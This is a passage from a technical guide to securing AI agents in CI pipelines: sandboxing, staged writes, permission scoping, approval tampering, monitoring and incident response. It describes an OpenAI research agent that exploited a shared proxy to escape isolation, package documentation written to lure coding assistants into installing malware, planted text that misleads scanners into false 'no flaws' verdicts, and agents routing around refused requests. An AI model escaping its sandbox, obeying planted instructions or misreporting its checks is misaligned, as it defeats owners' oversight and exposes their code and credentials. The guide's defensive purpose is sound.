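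*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) treats the incident as a familiar design mistake, in which supposedly isolated agents shared one component with network access. OpenAI partly supports this view in its report, conceding that blocking direct access "proved insufficient when workloads can reach and exploit shared services". But the agents' abilities also mattered. An internal research model trained for persistence drove most of the attack, and an ordinary pipeline agent is much less likely to attempt anything similar on its own. The design still matters for ordinary pipelines because many companies use a shared package proxy, which a human attacker could target through a compromised job.

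OpenAI has since removed the proxy from this research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines with two independent layers of network control, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that such code can reach.

A secure proxy can still deliver a malicious library, because a network rule that lets an agent install packages cannot establish that a particular package is safe. Vuksan describes PromptMink, a campaign that ReversingLabs links to a North Korean group. The attackers wrote package documentation to persuade AI coding assistants to use their packages, and in one case an agent added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project.

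GitHub's package firewall, which is separate from its planned egress firewall, checks packages. GitHub (2026) opened it to Enterprise Cloud customers as a public preview on 20 October. It can hold back new releases for a set period and compare packages with a database of known malware. So far it covers only npm packages, and it protects only machines that the owner has configured to use it. Owners still need an egress filter, because hostile code could otherwise contact a registry directly.

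### Isolation for the example scanner

The example scanner can keep its agent and the running program on separate machines. In the scan job, the agent reads the code in a container and writes a test for each flaw it suspects. A new job then builds the program and runs the tests on a virtual machine of its own:

```yaml
  test:
    needs: scan
    permissions: {}
    # Download the code and the agent's tests as files.
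    # Fetch libraries with their installation scripts turned off.
    # Build and test in a container started with "--network none".
    # Save the output as a file for the report job.
```

This job has no model key, and its job token has no permissions. The scan job saves the copy of the code before the agent starts, so the agent cannot alter what the new job tests. Turning off installation scripts prevents a malicious library from running commands as soon as the job installs it, while the network is still open. A library that needs such a script can run it later, inside the container that has no network access.

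The report job should wait for both of the other jobs, and the repository's rules should require all three to succeed. Each part of the scanner can then have a short list of destinations:

| Part of the scanner | Destinations it may contact |
|---|---|
| Step that downloads advisories before the agent starts | The chosen advisory databases |
| Agent's container | The proxy that holds the model key |
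| Step that fetches libraries | The company's package proxy |
| Container that builds and tests the program | None |
| Report job | GitHub |

If the agent needs an advisory that the first step did not download, the gateway can offer a lookup tool that accepts only a package's name and version. The model proxy must connect to the provider, and the runner software must connect to GitHub. A filter outside the machines should allow only these destinations and the ones in the table. If the program under test breaks out of its container, it may still be able to send the private source code to GitHub, but it will find no model key or publishing token.

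GitHub discards each hosted virtual machine after its job, along with the containers, libraries and anything an attacker has planted there. A company with its own runners should start a new virtual machine for every job. The saved copy of the code lasts longer than the machines, so the team should set it to expire quickly. The team can keep the reports. None of these jobs should write to a cache that a release job reads.

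The package proxy also persists between runs, so the scanner should have read-only access to it, with a different short-lived credential for each job. This prevents one run from leaving files or instructions for the next. The team has to install the proxy's security updates promptly and restrict which registries it can contact.

This arrangement makes the scanner less capable, because the agent cannot watch a test fail, correct it and try again. The program under test can also falsify its own output, so a person should review any unconfirmed suspicion, and it should not count as a pass. A team that wants repeated attempts could provide a service that starts a new virtual machine for each test. Every scan would then depend on that service, which would need the same care as the package proxy.

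## Limiting the actions the agent can take

An isolated agent can still misuse the actions its job requires. An attacker who misleads the example scanner can try to make it post spam, propose a harmful patch or approve a flawed change. The owner can limit the scanner's actions with rules that ordinary software enforces outside the model.

### Five levels of limit

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents get permission to act. They argue that software should authorise each tool call when the agent makes it, instead of trusting the agent for the whole job because it holds a valid credential. Rules can restrict tool calls at five levels:

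| What the rule limits | Example for the scanner | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools the agent sees | Search code, read files, look up advisories, write tests, submit a report | Misuse any of these tools |
| When it may call them | One report per run, and no tool calls after it | Make that report false |
| Which arguments it may use | The report always goes to the pull request that started the run | Influence the report's text |
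| How much data returns | A lookup returns one advisory of limited length | Plant instructions in the advisory |
| What it may delegate | It cannot start other workflows or agents | Mislead a person who reads the report |

Rules about when an agent can act may depend on the state of the repository. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describes how GitHub Agentic Workflows restricts an agent's changes. For example, an agent can ask to assign an issue to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, but the owner can require the issue to have certain labels first. The software checks the labels immediately before making the assignment.

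Rules about a tool's arguments matter because a harmless tool can do damage when used on the wrong target. By default, GitHub's system takes the number of the issue or pull request from the event that started the workflow and ignores any number the agent supplies. This prevents the flaw in Google's example labeller, where text in one issue could cause the workflow to relabel another. A workflow that handles a batch of issues has no single triggering issue, so its owner has to let the agent choose which issue to act on, and a script should then check that each chosen issue is in the batch.

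Limiting the data that an agent's actions return gives it less to leak and exposes it to less text from outsiders. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that labels each item by its secrecy and trustworthiness, and withholds items below the agent's minimum level of trust. This could keep outsiders' comments from an agent that summarises issues, but a scanner still has to read the outsiders' code it inspects.

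A series of permitted calls can also add up to something the owner would have refused. An agent allowed to read any file can copy the whole repository by reading every file. The two main unsolved problems in the field, according to Surapani and colleagues, are limiting this accumulation and enforcing rules while the agent runs.

An agent's ability to start other workflows needs its own limit because those workflows run with their own permissions and secrets. An agent with a read-only token could publish software by starting the release workflow. GitHub lets an agent start only the workflows its owner has listed, and by default only from the repository's default branch.

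### Why a general shell undoes a narrow tool list

Limiting the scanner's file-reading tool to the source folder doesn't protect other files if the scanner also has a shell. A one-line command can read any file that the agent's account can open, which GitHub warns may include login keys and workflow logs.

Allowing only certain shell commands offers limited protection, because many ordinary commands can run other programs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a routine installation command that runs whatever code the file contains. Git can also run other programs, because a repository's Git settings can name programs for it to start. GitHub lists this as a threat to its own system, where an agent might plant such settings so that the programs start when a process holding a write token runs Git there.

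An owner who gives an agent a general shell should assume that the agent can do anything its account, files, network and credentials allow. The tool list may still prevent accidents, but the agent's real limits are its sandbox and permissions.

The example scanner does not need a shell in its scan job, where it reads code and writes tests. But the test job runs those tests as programs, so the scanner effectively has a shell on the test machine. This is acceptable because the test job has no useful credentials and runs the tests without a network connection.

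### How GitHub carries out a staged write

A staged write is a change that the agent requests and a separate, checked step carries out. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a proposed fix goes through these steps:

1. The owner lists the kinds of change the agent may request and the maximum number of each. A compiler creates one tool for each kind, so an agent that may only open pull requests has no tool for closing issues. If the owner lists nothing, the agent may open one issue by default, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*.
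2. The agent runs with a read-only token. To propose a fix, it calls the pull request tool with a title and a description.
3. The tool server checks the request's format and adds it to a file. It tells the agent that the call succeeded, although nothing on GitHub has changed yet.
4. When the agent finishes, its job uploads the file.
5. A separate job with write permission downloads the file. It checks the format again, counts the requests of each type, cleans the text and confirms that the agent may write to the target repository.
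6. If the request passes, this job opens the pull request, by default as a draft.

The text cleaning removes hidden comments, which an attacker could use to pass instructions from one agent to the next. It also stops the agent from notifying people the owner has not approved and can remove links to unlisted websites. For pull requests, GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* gives default limits of 100 files and 1,024 kilobytes per patch. The owner can name protected files. If a patch changes one of them, the system can open an issue for review instead of a pull request.

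GitHub can add an AI check of the requested changes and patches. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this check uses the same AI engine as the main workflow by default. Text that deceives the agent may therefore also deceive the check.

If the owner sets a cap of three pull requests and the agent requests four, the write job rejects all four before creating any. GitHub chose this rule to avoid leaving a half-finished set of changes. A failed content check affects only the request concerned, so if one of three pull requests names a forbidden repository, the other two can still go ahead.

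The cap applies to each type of change in each run. Someone who can start the workflow ten times could get 30 pull requests, and the cap does not restrict comments. The all-or-nothing rule also lets an attacker block useful work, because planted text that persuades the agent to request one extra fix makes the job discard the genuine fixes too. The workflow should therefore report a rejected batch as a failure.

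The specification is still a working draft, and its rules on writes to other repositories are inconsistent. Under one passage, these writes are rejected unless the owner has listed the permitted repositories, while under another, an empty list means no restriction. Owners should therefore list the permitted repositories explicitly.

Staged writes keep the write token away from the agent and limit the number and kind of changes, but they do not assess whether a change is good. GitHub acknowledges that a misled agent may still produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. A small patch containing a subtle back door could pass every automatic check, so a person has to review it before merging.

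### Permissions computed for each task

An agent that does several kinds of work needs different permissions at different times. If it always holds enough for its most demanding task, it has too many for the others. One solution is to compute the permissions when each task begins:

*permissions granted = what the role allows ∩ what the policy allows ∩ what the task needs*

The symbol ∩ means that a permission must appear in all three sets. Suppose an agent's role allows it to read private code, comment, open pull requests and fetch web pages, but the company's policy forbids combining private code with web access. Reviewing a change that links to a web page requires reading code, commenting and fetching the page. The agent receives only the first two permissions, so it loses the unneeded ability to open pull requests but also the web access that the task requires.

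In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a system that limits an agent's permissions to those its task needs. The test used 600 invented office tasks at a fictional company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. A role limit capped the permissions each department could use. A small language model predicted the required permissions from the task description, and three policy rules removed dangerous combinations, such as permission to both read a database and contact outside websites.

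Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. The main measure was the share of permissions removed, compared with an agent that always holds all 15. High-risk permissions counted three times as much as low-risk ones.

| Controls in use | Weighted permissions removed | Test tasks denied something they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Role limit | 27.9% | 2% |
| Prediction from the task | 84.2% | 21% |
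| Role limit and prediction | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role limit, prediction and policy rules | 84.4% | 23% |

The reduction is large, but the measure also counts permissions removed by mistake, so a system that denied everything would score 100%. Before the experiment, Noyan set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied a permission they needed, and on average at least 90% of the permissions granted had to be necessary. No tested setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model, denied a needed permission in 11% of tasks at its main setting but granted unneeded permissions in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model.

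The policy rules added nothing while the predictions were working. When Noyan switched the predictions off to test the rules as a fallback, the rules removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the weighted permissions in three departments, but blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. For nearly every blocked task, the role included both permissions in a forbidden combination, although the task used only one. Checking the rules when the agent tries to use the second permission should avoid most of these mistakes, but Noyan did not test this.

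All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the experiment did not test any attacks. Noyan warns that an attacker who can influence the task description can make the model grant too many permissions. A pipeline agent usually has a fixed task, so its owner can avoid this by writing the permissions into the workflow file by hand. Predicting permissions with a model is more useful for a general assistant whose tasks vary.

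*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes letting permissions expand and contract during a task. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily add more, within an outer boundary set by its owner. Each addition draws on a budget that slowly refills. A separate rule, the ceiling, forbids the agent from combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something, however much budget it has left.

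The cost rises with the power of the permissions and with how close the agent is to the forbidden combination:

*cost per minute = total power of borrowed permissions ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination present)*

In the paper's example, an agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository after reading public issues, which count as untrusted input. Untrusted input is one of the three forbidden elements, so read access to the code, with a power of 1, costs 1 ÷ (1 − 1/3) = 1.5 units a minute. Write access has a power of 3 and adds a second element, so holding both permissions costs 4 ÷ (1 − 2/3) = 12 units a minute. Repeated requests raise the price further. The agent sees these prices and can save budget by reading first and borrowing write access only when the fix is ready. In the simulation, this cost 93 units, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for 20 minutes.

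In a simulated attack, the agent received a planted instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent gained read access to eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, but the ceiling blocked both of its attempts to publish. The budget would have been little protection without the ceiling, since copying a file takes seconds.

These figures illustrate the idea and do not measure how well it works. The authors chose the prices and the agent's behaviour themselves, and they report no rate of wrongly denied actions. Some legitimate work would certainly hit the ceiling. An agent that has read both private code and outsiders' text could not publish anything, even after giving up its access, because it might remember what it read. The example scanner reads both, so it could not post its own report. A fixed script would have to check and post it, as in a staged write.

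### Whether the approved action is the one that runs

An owner can require a person's approval for actions that are too risky to automate. This works only if the reviewer understands the request and the system performs exactly what the reviewer approved.

Reviewers often see too little to judge the action they are asked to approve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 commercial systems that ask for approval and found that most present one command or call at a time. A command does not necessarily reveal its effects. For example, an approval prompt that shows only "python3 setup.py" does not show the code that the script will run.

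The code can also change after the approval. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) considers a reviewer who approves a workflow file, deploy.yml. The system records the file's hash and checks it before deployment. But the workflow also reads other files, which determine what access the deployed software gets. If somebody edits one of those, the hash of deploy.yml still matches, and the deployment goes ahead with permissions the reviewer never saw.

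Hossen counted how often this could happen in 20 public repositories. Of 5,251 commits, 542 changed a file that the approved run reads, and 296 of those (about 55%) did not change the approved file itself. One repository contributed 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 44%. These were ordinary edits, so the figures measure how often the opportunity arises, not how often attackers use it. In a demonstration on local copies, Hossen changed one line in a second file and reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check of the approved file did not detect the change.

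The simplest remedy is to approve a particular commit and run exactly that commit. This doesn't suit a standing approval, such as permission to run a certain deployment command for the next month, because any later edit would cancel the approval. A standing approval can instead cover the hashes of all the files the run reads. In Hossen's repositories, about one commit in ten would then have required a new approval.

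An agent is not reliable enough to list those files alone. Hossen asked OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to produce approval records for four tasks. The records covered every necessary file in 59 of 62 runs. But two records for a cloud deployment left out all 42 files that defined it, and nothing in the records revealed the omission. Hossen recommends that the approval software compute the hashes itself and check the list independently, for example against the deployment tool's log of the files it used.

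Commands and payments need similar protection. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested a design in which a gateway beyond the agent's reach stores the exact call, shows it to the reviewer and runs only the stored version. In scripted tests, this stopped attackers from substituting a different action, reusing an old approval or using an approval for more than the reviewer intended. The design does not stop harmful actions that the policy already allows without approval.

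### Fatigue from frequent requests

Reviewers pay less attention when requests are frequent. The software professionals in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

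Some users turn approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. People who turn prompts off may still watch the agent. Research cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the agent more often.

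An attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by making the agent send many requests. With a simulated human reviewer, this flooding succeeded in 45% to 60% of attempts even against the gateway that Pollishetty and Cargill tested. Refusing a request may not stop the agent either, because agents tend to look for another way to finish the task.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial products, the only alternative to asking the user for permission is often an AI reviewer that the user has little or no control over. A pipeline can avoid much of the problem by asking people to approve only the few actions that are hard to undo, such as merging code or publishing a release, and by showing them the resulting change instead of the command.

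### The example scanner's action list

The scanner's main task is to find flaws, so it needs few powers to change anything:

| Action | Permitted? | How the pipeline enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and look up advisories | Yes | The agent has a read-only token and a narrow lookup tool |
| Report findings | Yes | A fixed script sends them to a restricted list |
| Comment and give a verdict | Yes, on the pull request under review | The script takes its number from GitHub |
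| Propose fixes | Yes, up to three drafts per run | A separate job checks the patches and opens the pull requests |
| Approve or merge changes | No | The scanner has no tool for it, and the repository requires a person's approval |
| Dismiss alerts | No | The script can add findings but cannot close them |
| Edit workflows | No | The job rejects patches that touch the workflow folder |
| Change its own rules | No | The job rejects patches to the scanner's instructions, settings and tests |

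The ban on dismissing alerts prevents a misled scanner from erasing correct findings from earlier runs. The scanner can still recommend that a person dismiss an alert and explain why. GitHub's token permissions cannot enforce this rule, because the permission to upload code-scanning findings also covers dismissing them. The fixed script therefore has to allow uploads and block dismissals.

The scanner may report security flaws in workflow files, but a person should write the fixes, because a harmful edit to a workflow could give an attacker the credentials that the other controls protect. The last two rules restrict only the scanner's own patches. A programmer could still weaken the scanner in the pull request it is checking, so the repository should require the security team's approval for changes to these files.

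A cap on findings would be risky if the job discarded every finding when the total exceeded the cap. An attacker could then hide a serious flaw by adding dozens of obvious minor ones. GitHub sets no default cap on code-scanning alerts. A team that adds one should make the scan fail when the number of alerts exceeds it.

### Who may read the findings

The scanner's reports describe unfixed flaws and may include working exploits, so few people should be able to read them. Anyone can read a public repository, and contractors and staff from other teams may be able to read a company's private one.

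The comment on the pull request should give only the verdict and a reference number. The exploit and other details belong in a list that only the security team and the programmers responsible can read. A fix can also reveal a flaw, so if the flaw is already in released software, the team should prepare the fix privately and publish it with the new release.

Findings can also leak by less obvious routes. GitHub warns that an error message may copy private data into a public log, and that an agent may include private code in an issue it opens in a public repository. By default, its system stops workflows that handle private data from writing to public places, but an owner can turn this protection off. People who can read the repository can usually download the file that carries the report from the scan job to the report job, so the team should make that file expire quickly and keep the permanent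 copy in the restricted list.

### When the scanner wrongly finds no flaws

None of these rules can correct a false report of "no flaws found". GitHub's tool for posting a verdict accepts "success" from the agent as one of seven valid outcomes, and the write job cannot check whether it is true.

The pipeline can at least avoid counting a missing result as a pass. GitHub gives its agents separate messages for "no action was needed" and "the task could not be completed", and treats the second as a failure even if the agent's program ends normally. The example scanner should also fail if its report is missing or omits a file it was supposed to check. These checks catch crashes and unfinished work, but an agent can still falsely report that it checked everything.

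A second scanner can catch some of the flaws the first one misses. Suppose one scanner misses 20% of serious flaws and another misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, only 6% of serious flaws get past both. But if the second scanner also misses everything the first one misses, 20% still get past both. Two AI scanners that use the same model are likely to share many mistakes, and the same planted text may mislead both.

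A conventional scanner is a better second check because it doesn't follow instructions in the code, although it finds only the kinds of flaw its rules describe. The pipeline should block a change if either scanner reports a serious flaw. This increases false alarms. If each scanner wrongly blocks 5% of sound changes, the two together could block up to 10%.

The team can also plant known flaws in test copies of its code and count how many the scanner finds. If the scanner finds all 30 of a varied set of test flaws, the team can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 10% of flaws of that kind. The result is weak evidence of how well it finds subtler flaws, and a scanner that does well on these tests can still be misled by text in a real pull request.

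The team could check a particular run by planting a flaw in the scanner's copy of the proposed change. A scanner that obeyed an instruction to report nothing would omit the planted flaw, and the pipeline would reject its verdict. The planted flaw must never reach the real code, and a script has to remove it from the report. A careful attacker could still get past this check by telling the scanner to ignore one function, since the scanner would then report the planted flaw and pass the real one. A person still needs to review changes to code where a missed flaw would do serious harm, such as the login system.

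## Monitoring the agent and responding to a compromise

A misled agent or a tampered scanner can finish with a normal-looking result. The Trivy malware did so, and Microsoft also saw it delete its temporary files on companies' own runners. A team that looks only at passes and failures would miss such an attack. To notice it and work out the damage, the team needs records from components the attacker does not control.

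### Records needed to reconstruct a run

| Record | Component that should make it | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, actor and commit | GitHub | Who started the run, and on which version of the code |
| Versions of the actions, harness and model, and hashes of instruction files | A lock file and a fixed step that runs before the agent | Whether somebody replaced the code or the instructions |
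| Model requests and replies | The proxy that holds the model key | What the agent had read before it acted |
| Tool calls, including refused ones | The gateway to the tools | What the agent tried to do |
| Processes and file changes | A monitor on the runner | What the agent's commands actually did |
| Network connections | The firewall | Where data may have gone |
| Credential use | The service that accepts the credential | Whether anybody used it outside the run |
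| Writes | The job that carries them out, and GitHub | What changed |

Every record needs the run's identifier and an accurate timestamp so investigators can order events from different components. Audit logs with reliable timestamps showed that Trivy's stolen token was already in use the day before hackerbot-claw attacked.

GitHub Agentic Workflows divides logging in a similar way. Its firewall records destinations, its API proxy metadata about model requests, and its gateway tool calls. GitHub also logs when a program in the agent's container reads environment variables, where secrets are often stored. Metadata alone may not explain why an agent acted, so a team investigating a prompt injection would also want the full text of the requests. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the system's protections do not cover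 custom jobs. Owners who add them should check what records those jobs produce.

GitHub (2026) made lock files for workflows generally available in October. A lock file lists the exact commit of each action, including actions that other actions call, and GitHub runs those commits even if somebody moves a tag. The file's history helps establish which action versions a past run loaded. The lock file does not cover the model or the agent's instruction files, so a separate step has to record those.

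For customers on its Enterprise plan, GitHub has recorded since 2021 which secrets it gives to each job's runner. After a compromise, these records are a good starting point for deciding which credentials to revoke. At launch, they were available only through GitHub's API, not on the audit log page.

The runner should never hold the only copy of a record. Hostile code with administrator rights can stop a monitor or edit its files, and GitHub discards its hosted machines after each job. Each component should immediately send its records to external storage where it can add entries but not change or delete them.

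GitHub can continuously copy an enterprise's audit and Git events to the company's own storage. According to GitHub's *Streaming the audit log for your enterprise*, no events are lost if the stream is paused for up to seven days. After a longer pause, only the last week of the backlog is sent, and after three weeks or more, none of it is. An intruder with an administrator's account might pause the stream to hide their activity, so the team should also get an alert when records stop arriving.

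The records are sensitive because model requests contain private code and monitoring software can log credentials by accident. StepSecurity's *Changelog* lists a November 2026 fix for error logs that could include credentials from signed storage links. Access to these records should be as restricted as access to the scanner's findings.

### Fixed rules and baselines

A fixed rule raises an alarm when an event matches a description written in advance. For example, Microsoft published a search for commands containing domains that the Trivy attackers used. Such a rule rarely raises false alarms, but the attackers used a new domain for each of the KICS and LiteLLM attacks, so a list made after the Trivy attack would have missed both.

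Rules about behaviour last longer than lists of domains. The Trivy malware queried the cloud metadata service, an internal address from which a cloud machine can get temporary credentials. So did malware that Microsoft analysed in April, from a package for the password manager Bitwarden. A rule against such queries in jobs with no cloud tasks would have caught both.

Exceptions in a detection rule can hide attacks. Another of Microsoft's searches looks for commands that list every secret in a Kubernetes cluster, but it excludes those started by a program called "claude" and any command that contains the word. Microsoft does not explain the exception, which may be there to prevent false alarms when coding agents run such commands legitimately. It would also hide a Claude agent that had been misled, or an attacker who added the word to a command.

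Baseline detection compares each run with earlier runs of the same job. StepSecurity's *Anomalous Outbound Network Calls* describes a machine-learning model that learns which network destinations a job normally contacts and flags calls to any others. This can catch an attack that nobody has described before, but not one that uses a familiar destination such as GitHub. It also works less well for agents than for fixed scripts, because an agent may take different steps each time. Baselines are most useful for parts of the pipeline that should hardly vary, such as the job that posts the report.

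Both methods depend on what the monitor can capture. Until November 2026, StepSecurity's monitor for self-hosted machines could not capture the encrypted web traffic of programs written in Go, a common language for build tools. According to GitHub's *Customize the agent firewall*, the Copilot agent's firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not tool servers or set-up steps.

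### How a baseline caught the tj-actions attack

Runner monitoring caught the March 2025 attack on tj-actions/changed-files, an action that more than 23,000 repositories used. The altered action downloaded a script from gist.githubusercontent.com, which serves code snippets shared by GitHub users. StepSecurity's Harden-Runner flagged the address as unexpected in the workflow's traffic, according to *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025). StepSecurity sells Harden-Runner, but OSV's public advisory (*GHSA-mrrh-fwg8-r2c3*) and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team also credit it with the detection.

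Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, puts the compromise at 16:57:45 UTC on 14 March. StepSecurity published its warning on the same date but did not give the time. The warning came within about seven hours of the compromise if the date is in UTC, or about 14 hours if it is in US Pacific time. By then, some public repositories had printed secrets in build logs that anyone could read.

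Harden-Runner detected the script's download but not the theft of the secrets, which leaked through the build log that every job writes to. If the attackers had put the whole script inside the action, the job might not have contacted any unusual address. An allowlist that admitted all of GitHub's domains would have permitted the download.

On 9 November, GitHub (2026) began a public preview of scanning workflow logs for secrets. The scan starts only after the run finishes and looks for credentials in the known formats of particular providers. The tj-actions malware encoded its output twice, which might have hidden the secrets from such a scan.

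After StepSecurity identified the address, teams could check for it with a fixed rule. Sharma advised them to search their past connections for it and inspect any run that had contacted it.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's pipelines run 10,000 times a day, or 70,000 times a week, and one run a week is malicious. The monitor catches every malicious run and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Each week it raises one true alarm and about 70 false ones:

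*share of alarms that are real = 1 ÷ (1 + 70) ≈ 1.4%*

At 15 minutes each, the 71 alarms would take nearly 18 hours a week to investigate. Staff who find nothing in 70 cases out of 71 may stop looking carefully. The false-alarm rate makes a large difference:

| False-alarm rate per run | False alarms a week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 0.14% |
| 0.1% | 70 | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 7 | 12.5% |
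| 0.001% | 0.7 | 59% |

Vendors may quote the false-alarm rate per event instead of per run. If a run makes 20 connections and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of connections, about 2% of runs, or almost 1,400 a week, will have at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent.

Combining alarms from many runs helps when an attacker has compromised a shared component. At the 0.1% rate, the company would expect one false alarm every two to three hours, so ten runs that contact the same new address within an hour would stand out. A library that has moved its download server could cause the same pattern. Combining alarms doesn't help when a malicious issue misleads one agent in a single run, because there are no related alarms from other runs.

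A decoy credential can give a clear signal that something is wrong. The team puts a fake cloud key in the agent's container and sets an alarm for any attempt to use it. No legitimate step needs the key, so an attempt means that an intruder has found it or the agent is exceeding its task.

### Which events to block and which to review

The right response depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as how likely it is. If the company automatically stopped every run that the monitor flagged, it would wrongly interrupt about 70 of its 70,000 weekly runs, and programmers could restart them. But if it replaced all its credentials after every alarm, it could hardly release any software.

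The pipeline should block an event if no legitimate run needs it and software can recognise it exactly. Examples include a connection outside the allowlist, an attempt to read the runner's memory, a request for a forbidden type of write, and an instruction file that differs from the approved version. An alert alone would often come too late.

A person should review events that are sometimes legitimate, such as an agent reading far more files than usual or a sudden rise in the share of changes that pass. The reviewer should see all related alarms and the records of the run together, because an unusual command may look harmless on its own.

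### GitHub's Actions Data Stream

GitHub announced the Actions Data Stream in March 2026 to give companies a central record of their pipelines. It plans to send events in near real time to a company's storage or analysis system on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. The events include details of workflows, jobs, and the actions they load. GitHub plans to add network activity and policy check results later. It does not mention an agent's prompts or tool calls in the plan, so a team would still need records from the model proxy and the gateway.

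GitHub promises to deliver each event at least once, so the same event may arrive twice. The receiving system should remove duplicates before it counts alarms.

GitHub aimed to release the stream in public preview between late June and late September, and to make it generally available between late September and late December. GitHub's July list of completed changes did not include the stream, and GitHub appears not to have announced its launch by early December. Teams should confirm they have access before relying on it. The July list did include a technical preview of GitHub's egress firewall, a more limited stage than the planned public preview. At that point the firewall recorded outbound traffic but could not block it.

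### A second model as reviewer

A team with too many alarms might use a second model to sort them. This can save time, but the same planted text may deceive both models, and the second may repeat the first's mistakes. Even models from different companies may share some mistakes because they are trained on similar material. An attacker can also get the agent to include a message to the second model in its report.

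The agent's explanation is another risk, since a misled agent may give a convincing reason for a harmful action. The reviewing model should therefore work mainly from the firewall's and gateway's records of what the agent did. Even these records can contain text written by an attacker, such as a file name or web address.

The second model can raise an alarm's priority, but it should not be able to close an alarm or override a block.

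### The order of a response

Once a team has good reason to believe that an attacker has compromised its pipeline, it should take these steps in order:

1. Stop the runs. The team cancels running jobs and disables the affected workflows in every repository that uses the compromised component. This ends the jobs' tokens and keeps new secrets away from the malware. A company with its own runners should disconnect the machines and preserve their disks as evidence.
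2. Revoke all exposed credentials together. Since June 2026, GitHub's enterprise customers have been able to revoke all of one user's GitHub credentials at once. The team has to revoke cloud keys, publishing tokens and model keys with the services that issued them.
3. Isolate caches and artifacts, the files that jobs save for later use. No job should read anything written since the first suspicious run. The team keeps copies for investigators and starts again with empty stores, including the package proxy's.
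4. Find the affected releases. The team checks whether each recent release used the compromised component, a suspect cache or an exposed credential. It also compares the package registry's list of versions with its own pipeline runs, because a thief with a publishing token can release software without using the pipeline. It withdraws suspect versions and rebuilds them from reviewed code on a clean machine.
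5. Notify users. The notice should list the affected versions and times, what the malicious code could steal, which credentials to replace and which version is safe.

If people are still downloading a malicious release, the team should withdraw it and warn them while the first steps are under way, without waiting for a complete investigation. StepSecurity published its tj-actions warning while it was still investigating, then added that all versions appeared to be affected. Speed matters because attackers use stolen credentials quickly. The KICS attack came four days after the Trivy attack, and the LiteLLM attack came a day later.

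### Why revoking credentials one by one can fail

Suppose an intruder has stolen a GitHub administrator's token and a token for publishing packages. The team replaces them on the same day, but not at the same time:

| Time | What the team does | What the intruder does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Revokes the publishing token and stores a new one as a secret | Keeps the administrator's token |
| 10:20 | Starts checking old releases | Adds a workflow that sends out the new publishing token |
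| 12:00 | Revokes the administrator's token and ends the response | Publishes malware with the new publishing token |

By noon the team has revoked both stolen tokens, but the intruder has a new one that works. Aqua was slow to replace Trivy's credentials, which may have let the attackers back in the same way.

The team should revoke every old credential before it creates any new ones, even though releases will stop in the meantime. If it can't revoke them all at once, it should start with those that can read or create others. It should then remove any workflows, accounts, login keys and runners that the intruder added, and end cloud sessions opened with the stolen keys, because a session may stay active after its key is revoked. Finally, the team should test each old credential to confirm that it no longer works. This test would have revealed Cline's mistake with its npm token.

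Monitoring has to continue after the response. Since November 2026, StepSecurity customers have been able to mark a threat as remediated and get a new alert if it reappears.

### Alert rules for the example scanner

If the example scanner runs 200 times a day, a 0.1% false-alarm rate produces only about one or two false alarms a week. One team can investigate all of them. It could start with these rules:

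| Event | Automatic response | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to contact an address outside its list | Block the connection, and stop the run after five attempts | Review the address if the run stopped |
| The scanner's instructions or settings differ from the approved version | Stop before the agent starts | The security team reviews the difference |
| A process tries to read the runner's memory | Stop the run and disconnect the machine | Investigate immediately |
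| The agent requests a forbidden change or exceeds a limit | Reject the request and fail the scan | Review the text that the agent read |
| The run exceeds its time or spending limit | Stop the run and fail the scan | Look for a loop or misuse of the model |
| Monitoring records are missing | Fail the scan | Repair the monitor, then repeat the scan |
| The code contains text that appears to instruct an AI reviewer | Withhold the pass | A person reviews the change |
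| Somebody uses the decoy credential | Stop all scans and revoke the model key | Begin the full response |

The limit is five attempts because an agent may try to download documentation or a missing library, which is usually harmless. The team should adjust the limit after watching ordinary runs. It should also check the share of changes that pass each week, because a misled scanner may trigger none of these rules.

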